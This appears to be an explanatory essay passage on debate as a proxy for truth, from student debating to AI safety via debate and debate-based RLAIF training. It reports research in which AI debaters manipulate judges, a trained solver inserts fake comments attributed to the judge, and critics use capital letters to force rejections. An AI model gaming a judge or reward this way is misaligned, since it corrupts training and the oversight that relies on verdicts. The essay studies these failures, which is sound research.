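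The defenders also said that debate has other aims. The same judge reported learning from it how to repeat an opponent's case as well as the opponent could, find strong arguments against their own beliefs, and identify the disagreement that decides a question. Hearing better debaters argue equally convincingly for one side and then the other had also taught the judge to distrust the feeling of being convinced. But the judge thought they might have learned more from judging than from speaking, and would not recommend competitive debate as the best way to learn any of this. The debater from the American league added that people who know the truth but can't persuade anyone have little power to act on it.

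Habryka agreed that being able to argue for a view one does not hold is useful, but he doubted that winning arguments resemble the ones a person would use to find the truth. He also thought that constantly switching sides could teach people to avoid deciding which side is right. He said that friends could make real progress on a hard question in an hour's conversation, while an hour of competitive debate might leave them with worse beliefs than they started with.

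### Anti-debates

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, had made a similar complaint four years earlier in *Projects I’d like to see* (2017). He objected that debaters defend a position instead of working out what is true, and that rhetoric tends to matter more than evidence. He suggested that student groups try "anti-debates", in which two people start by stating their real views and then discuss them in public. A panel would score them on the quality and breadth of their arguments, their understanding of the other view, how well their confidence matched the evidence, and their willingness to change their minds.

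In *What Our Politics Needs Now*, Limberg and Barnes (2019) imagine an exchange between two presidential candidates in which each must explain the other's position until the other agrees that the explanation is right. The candidates gain points for asking questions to understand each other and for solving an objection together, and lose points for asking questions as attacks or for agreeing to disagree. They win or lose together, but the one with more points also becomes the most valuable participant.

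Scoring these virtues directly would reward the concessions that ordinary debate discourages. But the scores would still be proxies, and some look easy to exploit. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim could say at the start that they are 90% sure, then come down to 70% during the discussion and get credit for an open mind. Points for reaching agreement could also favour a compromise when one person was right from the start. Anti-debate judges would also struggle to decide whether someone's confidence suited the evidence, because they couldn't score a stated probability against what happened, as a forecasting contest can. They would have only their own opinion of the evidence, which the ordinary intelligent voter standard tries to keep out of the decision.

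A former British Parliamentary debater replied to MacAskill on the forum in 2018, arguing that defending an assigned side forces people to find arguments they would have missed from a neutral position, so participants and listeners may end up with a fuller understanding. The debater added that speakers have a reason to be clear because opponents are ready to twist vague statements. The debater also thought that arguing many sides had made them more modest about politics, but noted that nobody had tested this and that debaters might even become too modest. The post covered only benefits, and one reader objected that leaving out the harms went against the spirit of an anti-debate.

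Another reader argued that timed speeches favor familiar arguments. Judges need little explanation of an argument they have heard many times, so a debater can make it in a few seconds, while an unfamiliar one may take minutes. Even judges who assess every argument fairly may therefore hear more of the popular arguments than of the best ones. A timed anti-debate would have the same problem.

### Do debaters come to believe their own side?

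Some of the disagreement on the forum was about a testable question, whether debaters come to believe the positions they defend. Habryka feared that they would. The British Parliamentary judge thought this made little sense, because debaters know that their sides are assigned at random, have probably argued the opposite at some point, and "are not idiots".

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online. The experiments covered 19 motions. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any systematic difference between the two sides' beliefs after the assignment must come from the assignment or what followed it. The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after their 15 minutes of preparation, and after the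 debate but before hearing the result.

Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen border-free area. They also estimated the probability that government teams would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion, which measured their confidence in the case itself rather than in their own skill at presenting it. For both kinds of question, a proper scoring rule set their chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters also chose one of nine ways to divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

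The two sides had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. This table shows how far apart their beliefs were later. Positive numbers mean that debaters leaned towards the side they had to argue.

| Measure | After preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (percentage points) | 5.9 (6.9 online) | 7.9 (online only) |
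| Donations (steps on the nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparing one side was therefore enough to shift what debaters believed, even with money at stake for accuracy. The donation gap before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted less than half as much as those of others, but their confidence shifted just as much. Judges at the online tournaments expected these effects. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict the gaps, they estimated about 10 points for factual beliefs and 8 for confidence, both slightly more than the true figures.

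Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21% of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies, or about 28% excluding donations. The laboratory figures may be too high, since journals prefer striking results and researchers may have chosen topics on which people are easily swayed. The effect also varied greatly between motions. For a motion on using private military companies against terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

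Hearing the other side did not reliably close the gap. No change between the second and third surveys was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a modest narrowing. Debaters did take in opposing arguments, as the average number they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online tournaments. The shift in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large at the end of the tournament, which for most motions was the next day.

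Debate did seem to reduce factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters. Before the debates, their beliefs differed by 4.6 points in the directions their politics would suggest, and afterwards by 1.4 points. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the contrast makes sense because many debaters had been arguing against their own politics. The debate gave them an hour's practice in defending their assigned side and no reason to defend their political views.

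Debaters whose beliefs fitted their side also scored slightly higher with the judges. This held for beliefs they had reported before learning the motion, so good preparation making debaters both more confident and more persuasive doesn't fully explain it. The evidence is weak because the result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, the contest rewards debaters for convincing themselves of their side, which makes their beliefs less accurate. Online debaters' answers gave them about a 65% chance of winning the prize, compared with 69% for judges answering the same questions. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have given them a 75% chance.

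On this point Habryka was closer to the truth than the defender who dismissed the worry, although the shift was only six or seven points. The experiments do not test his claim that friends talking for an hour would do better, because no group discussed the motions without competing. They also do not show whether the ordinary intelligent voter standard stops bad tactics, or whether years of debating make people more open-minded. Experienced debaters showed a smaller factual bias, but this could be because practice reduces the bias or because people who resist it are more likely to stay in debating.

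### What student debate is for

Judges' decisions are a bad proxy for whether a motion is true, and they have to be if a tournament is to identify good debaters. If judges always gave the top two places to the side that was right, every team would have a 50% chance of finishing in the top half however well it argued, because sides are assigned at random. Organisers therefore look for motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and judges try to ignore their own views of the subject. Habryka was right that winning has little to do with truth, but "Goodharted" may be the wrong word, because the result of a round was never a good measure of whether its motion was true.

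British Parliamentary debate seems to work much better as a game than as a way to seek the truth. Random sides and surprise motions keep rounds fair and unpredictable, and the lack of evidence matters less in a game because all debaters have the same 15 minutes to prepare.

The defenders rely most on the goal of skill, and a Goodhart effect is the real danger for that goal. Winning probably reflects an ability to build and answer arguments, but fashions such as calling every reason "structural" can weaken that connection. The evidence that the ability carries over to life outside debating is mostly personal testimony. AI chatbots add a new difficulty. One student described taking a file of arguments written entirely by a chatbot to the world championships and reading parts of it word for word in a round. Organisers of the 2026 Australasian and Asian championships banned all electronic devices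 in every round to keep debaters from consulting chatbots during preparation, and the organisers of the world championships plan to do the same.

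## AI debate judged by people

Some AI safety researchers want to use debate to find out which side is right, a question that judges of student debates try not to ask. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and people can't give useful ratings when an answer is too hard for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping the person judge with a second AI system, which tries to win by finding fault with the first one's answer. The goal is a true answer, and the proxy is the judge's verdict. A debater can win the verdict by being right or by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors.

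### How the proposal works

Two AI systems each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than either system, then picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and developers would use the verdicts to train the systems. After training, a user could ask for an answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point, and does not need a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument and stops when one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

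The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth, and competition keeps the judge's verdict a good proxy for the truth. Irving and colleagues say the claim needs testing, since it could hold for some judges and questions but not others.

Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, unlike those of student debate, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so nobody has to argue for a falsehood. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas a policy debater has to answer all of them. Adding weak arguments therefore just gives the opponent more to attack. This rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence, where one bad piece shouldn't decide the debate. For those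 cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long that takes. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations will reach the right answer to any of these problems. With one system supplying evidence and no opponent, the same judge could handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

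Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent helps a judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She has to give a separate count for each half of the range, so she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. Her counts must add up to the total she is defending, so at least one of them is always wrong. After a few more rounds she is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 times 13. With a billion numbers instead of 100, this takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still checks only the addition in each round and one number at the end.

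The theorem assumes that Bob always knows which half contains the error, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge never gets the last step wrong, and that the question breaks down into steps with definite answers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method with a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the classifier. Neither could lie about a pixel. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Debate made its task easier in one way, because it had to choose between two digits instead of ten, but the lying program could pick whichever wrong digit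 worked best.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. Dishonest debaters dodged precise questions, or said something ambiguous and later picked whichever meaning suited them. New rules could deal with many of these tricks. For example, Barnes and Christiano proposed countering ambiguity by saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant.

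Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters, like entrants in forecasting contests, can improve their chance of winning by overstating their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. The two researchers therefore proposed training debaters to maximise their score under a proper scoring rule instead of their chance of winning.

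"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem for which it offers no remedy. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows where the error is. If the judge has time to examine only one step, the honest debater has to pick one at random, and will find the error in one debate out of 1,000 on average. In the rest, the judge sees a sound step and an opponent who insists that there is a mistake somewhere else.

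The judge would see the same debate whether an honest opponent knew that one of 1,000 steps was wrong but couldn't find it, or a dishonest opponent insisted that 1,000 sound steps contained a mistake. To have a 95% chance of telling these cases apart, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge in practice, because anyone can see that searching for factors is hard and that a failure to find one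 proves little.

The researchers worried more about ordinary-looking arguments, because they could build obfuscated ones for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, false sub-claims soon accumulate. The debater doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so even someone who could read the debater's private thoughts would not find the error there.

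This removes one of the conditions competition needs to work as a cure. The opponent has a strong incentive to expose the error, and the judge may be good, but the opponent can't find the error. This difficulty doesn't appear in the PSPACE theorem because the theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in a bad one, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

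### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters could avoid hiding places by writing out the whole argument in steps simple enough for a person. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, that version can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a way to keep the debate short without requiring anyone to locate the error:

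1. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

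If the prover correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of that error, and the estimator loses the same amount. Every round except the last checks the estimator's previous probabilities against its new ones. The last round checks them against the person's judgement.

In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can answer that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. This gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover will almost certainly pick a sound step, where the estimator is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can therefore defeat a false argument by honestly reporting that it doesn't know where the error is.

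The same answer also works against an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps were sound, an estimator that claimed one was wrong would again be off by only 0.1 points on each. The protocol therefore needs a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, meaning that small doubts about individual sub-claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In their example, two-thirds of published studies find a drug effective, so the claim that most studies support the drug would hold even if almost a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed. A long mathematical proof is usually much less stable, and they suggest leaving such proofs to proof-checking software.

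If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when its claim is true. In theory, the protocol therefore fails by rejecting good answers instead of accepting bad ones. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

An honest prover must also know the answer to every sub-claim it uses, and training must bring both systems close to their best strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models, which settled into degenerate strategies instead. Even with good training, the guarantee covers average performance over many questions, not every debate.

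The most important assumption for Goodhart's law is that whatever the human judge decides in the last round is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, although people can make mistakes when checking. Prover-estimator debate addresses errors that an opponent can't find, but not errors that an opponent finds and a judge fails to recognise.

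### Early and recent experiments with human judges

In an early experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results in a setting where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate, and many of their errors under consultancy arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

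Work by Khan and colleagues in 2024 bears most directly on Goodhart's law, because it varied how hard the speakers pushed for the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, since judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong. But when Khan and colleagues optimised debaters for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate. The same kind of pressure on the same proxy lowered accuracy with one speaker and raised it with two, as defenders of competition would predict. However, the debaters' advantage was access to a text the judges could not see, rather than better reasoning. A false claim about a text is fairly easy to expose when the opponent can also read the text.

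Later studies have moved to questions on which people have their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below half, so part of its gain may be a drift back towards the average.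 Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, which is encouraging, but judges were still wrong in about two debates out of five.

AI judges did not improve consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### A test of four manipulations

None of these experiments separated the effect of rhetoric from the effect of evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did so using four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers had suspected them most. Each debater made three speeches and could interpret the facts but not invent any.

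The researchers produced 68 dialogues, one plain and 16 manipulated for each story. In each manipulated dialogue, one side used one of four techniques. That side was accusing the real culprit in half of these dialogues and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants read one dialogue without seeing the original story, then said which side was accusing the real culprit. Participants earned an extra $0.50 for a correct answer.

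On average, manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No technique had a statistically significant effect alone, which is unsurprising with only about 75 readers for each. The four estimates were too similar to rank:

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts stated at the start | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
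| Fallacies | Relied on a common error of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and one additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The extra reason in the verbose speeches may explain some of their effect, and being swayed by a reason is not obviously a bias.

Liu and colleagues also filtered the dialogues before any participant saw them. Six AI models judged each manipulated dialogue and its plain version. The researchers kept the manipulated one only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI model, and unfiltered manipulations using the same techniques would probably have less effect. Because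 the participants played no part in choosing the dialogues, the filter did not inflate the estimate in the way that picking the luckiest scores would.

This probably makes the figure too high for a debater who merely happens to be wordy. The figure could still be too low for a debater trained to win, because training tries many variations and keeps whatever works on the judge. The study doesn't show whether it is, because the researchers told the models which techniques to use and did not test whether training would produce them.

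The opponent's speeches also stayed the same when the other side began to manipulate, so the opponent could not point out a false dilemma or ask for the jargon in plain English. The experiment shows that judges can be manipulated when nobody objects, but it doesn't show how much an objection would help.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the actual culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this difference as an effect of speaking order, but that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier.

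### When rhetoric that helps both sides does harm

Manipulation had no visible effect on overall accuracy. Participants were right in 37 of 72 plain debates (about 51%) and 153 of 297 manipulated ones (about 52%). The counts imply that they were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit was manipulating and 43% when the other debater was. The study had equal numbers of these two kinds of debate, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

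Rhetoric can make a judge less accurate even when it helps both sides equally. Suppose the true side's evidence is worth 2 points to a judge, a rhetorical flourish is worth 3 to either side, and the higher total wins. The true side always wins if neither debater uses a flourish or if both do. But if each debater independently uses a flourish half the time, the true side loses whenever only its opponent uses one, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, because the verdict now depends on something other than evidence. If the evidence were worth 4 points, a flourish could not outweigh it, and the true side would always win.

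Even-handed rhetoric therefore harms accuracy most when the judge would otherwise have been right and the rhetoric is strong enough to outweigh the evidence. Participants in the detective study were close to chance even in plain debates, so their overall accuracy had almost no room to fall. Repeating the experiment with debates that people usually judge correctly would be a better test.

Rhetoric does more harm if liars use it more than honest debaters do. In the example, if the liar always uses a flourish and the honest debater does so half the time, the liar wins 50% of debates. A debater with strong evidence needs tricks less, and an honest one may be reluctant to use fallacies. There is also usually one true answer and many false ones, so a liar can pick the falsehood that the judge is most likely to believe. In the handwritten-digit experiment, successful lies were concentrated on 8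 and 9, because the classifier was easily led to classify a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Rhetoric can also corrupt training before it affects accuracy. In the manipulated detective debates, the side that manipulated won 59% of verdicts, while the side that was right won 52%. A debater trained on those verdicts would have been rewarded more often for manipulating than for being right.

### Better judges

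One defence is to help judges notice manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 30% of participants who correctly named the manipulating side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, since discounting a manipulative speaker is a mistake when that speaker is right. Participants also reported biased argument in 49% of plain debates, nearly as often as in manipulated ones (55%).

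Another approach is to use several judges, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy after a debate was 62.5%. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case first did not improve accuracy.

Voting helps only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If manipulation lowers each judge's accuracy to 43%, the majority is right only about 40% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges is also risky. Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more accurate, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the detective study, however, the most confident participants were right less than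 half the time, and more confident participants were slightly more likely to side with the manipulator.

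## AI debate used to train models

Unlike the debaters in the detective-story experiment, a debater in training has to find its own rhetorical techniques. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the score is a judge's verdict, a trick that wins verdicts can spread from one debate in a thousand to nearly all of them.

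Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a model answers 60% of questions correctly. The judge then approves 62% of the model's answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand also happens to include a sentence that makes the judge approve 95% of answers, right or wrong. Someone who checked 100 answers would probably never see it. But training rewards approval, so it makes answers with the sentence more common. Once every answer includes it, the approval rate has risen from 62% to 95%, but the model still gets 60% of questions right. Training also no longer favors right answers, because the judge approves right and wrong ones at the same rate.

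The judge in this kind of training is often another AI model because there are too many answers for people to read. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Debate adds a critic that argues against each answer before the judge evaluates it.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a fixed judge with no critic. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model's score as the goal instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large one would score higher, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using its score as the proxy. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the goal score rose and then fell.

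They tracked how far optimisation had moved the language model with a distance d. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the model's answers before and after. Two formulas fit the change in the goal score:

- For best-of-N, it is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. With best-of-N, performance on the goal peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes about 37% of the way to the point where the gain disappears. A developer who can see only the proxy score would notice nothing unusual at the peak.

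Best-of-N applies pressure slowly, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula using up to 1,000 attempts and then confirmed it with 60,000. By their formula, if the peak came at 1,000 attempts, the whole gain would be lost at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can diverge much further, since each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

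Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. Optimised answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so its scores become less reliable. The regressional variant, caused by noise in the reward model, also makes the early gains smaller than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial variant from the models of 2022, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could manipulate a reward deliberately. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point did not improve the goal score it could reach at a given distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although that finding may depend on their training settings.

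Larger reward models and more ratings both helped, but the returns to more ratings diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only doubles the divergence that a developer can safely allow, and raises the gain by about 41%. If more human judgement adds so little, it makes sense to look for ways to help the judge instead.

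### Training with an opponent

Radhakrishnan tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Its debaters, built on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, argued over questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. Training raised the debaters' win rate from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants, who argued without an opponent, also made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

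During training, debaters came to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both groups with a second judge that was not used in training. The debaters who did best with the first judge also did best with the second (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

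Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the evidence for both answers. Each debater was assigned a side, so the experiment could measure whether the judge chose well but not whether training improved the answers a model gives by itself.

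Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the second question at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems:

1. The model, acting as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and argues against it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
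4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Both players could reason privately before writing, and the judge stayed the same throughout. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues had all the answers, but during debate training they used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one solver with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based directly on the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit on performance.

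### Measuring judge hacking

If most solutions are right, a judge that approves everything will be right most of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Its numerator is the number of right solutions approved times the number of wrong ones rejected, minus the number of wrong solutions approved times the number of right ones rejected. Its denominator is the square root of the product of four totals: the solutions approved, rejected, right and wrong.

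Suppose a judge sees 100 solutions, of which 75 are right, before and after the solver learns some tricks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Solver's average reward | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only eight points, but the coefficient falls by more than half. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the coefficient during training as reward hacking. The coefficient also falls if a critic makes the judge too harsh, so it can be used to detect hacking by either player.

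### With and without a critic

Without a critic, training followed the overoptimisation curve. The reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell, and accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the answer key produced a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the answer key.

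The two-point gain is modest. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

Some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower learning rather than from the critic, since a solver that learns more slowly will also take longer to discover tricks. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the size of each adjustment to a quarter and used only about half of each batch of examples to train the solver. Slower learning seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the solver reached its plateau about 40% of the way through the run and did not collapse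 afterward. Training a solver without a critic at the same slow rate would be a better test.

The solver trained without a critic began adding comments to its solutions that were falsely attributed to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The fake comments look like the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues had not expected from earlier models, though they don't show that the solver understood what it was doing. The solver that faced a critic didn't develop this habit, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

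A trick like impersonating the judge spreads easily because it works on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of the problems, what it learned from the answer key carried over to new problems much less well than when they trained on all of them, but what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over nearly as well.

Competition alone did not stop solvers from hacking the judge. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. Solvers hacked the judge faster than when it assessed one solution at a time. The solutions competed, but as with the rival sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*, neither solver could point out the other's mistakes. An opponent that could reply did help, at least in this case.

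Rewards influenced the models more than instructions did. One version of the critic's prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for conceding. This effect could also help developers. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

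### Critics that overpower the judge

The first debate runs, which had no limit on the length of critiques, failed. Critiques grew much longer, and because the judge was biased towards long arguments, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that always wins leaves the solver with nothing to learn from, because training compares attempts and needs right solutions to earn more reward than wrong ones. If the judge approves 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, being right raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points. If an overpowering critic reduces those figures to 2% and 1%, the difference is one point, which random variation in the votes can easily hide. The critic can have an advantage even in a zero-sum game, because it sees the solution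 before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward when it went over. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at length. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The word limit resembles the speed rules in some student debate leagues, but a program enforces it on every critique.

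The word limit also restricts honest criticism. If a subtle error takes 300 words to explain, a critic with 150 may fail to convince the judge, and the solver will earn a reward for a wrong answer. The limits didn't stop the critic from trying to hack the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. They don't object to a critic that attacks every solution, as a lawyer argues a case regardless of guilt, because developers would use only the solver's first answer after deployment. But they are concerned that they had to restrict the critic to make the method work. The paper concludes that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

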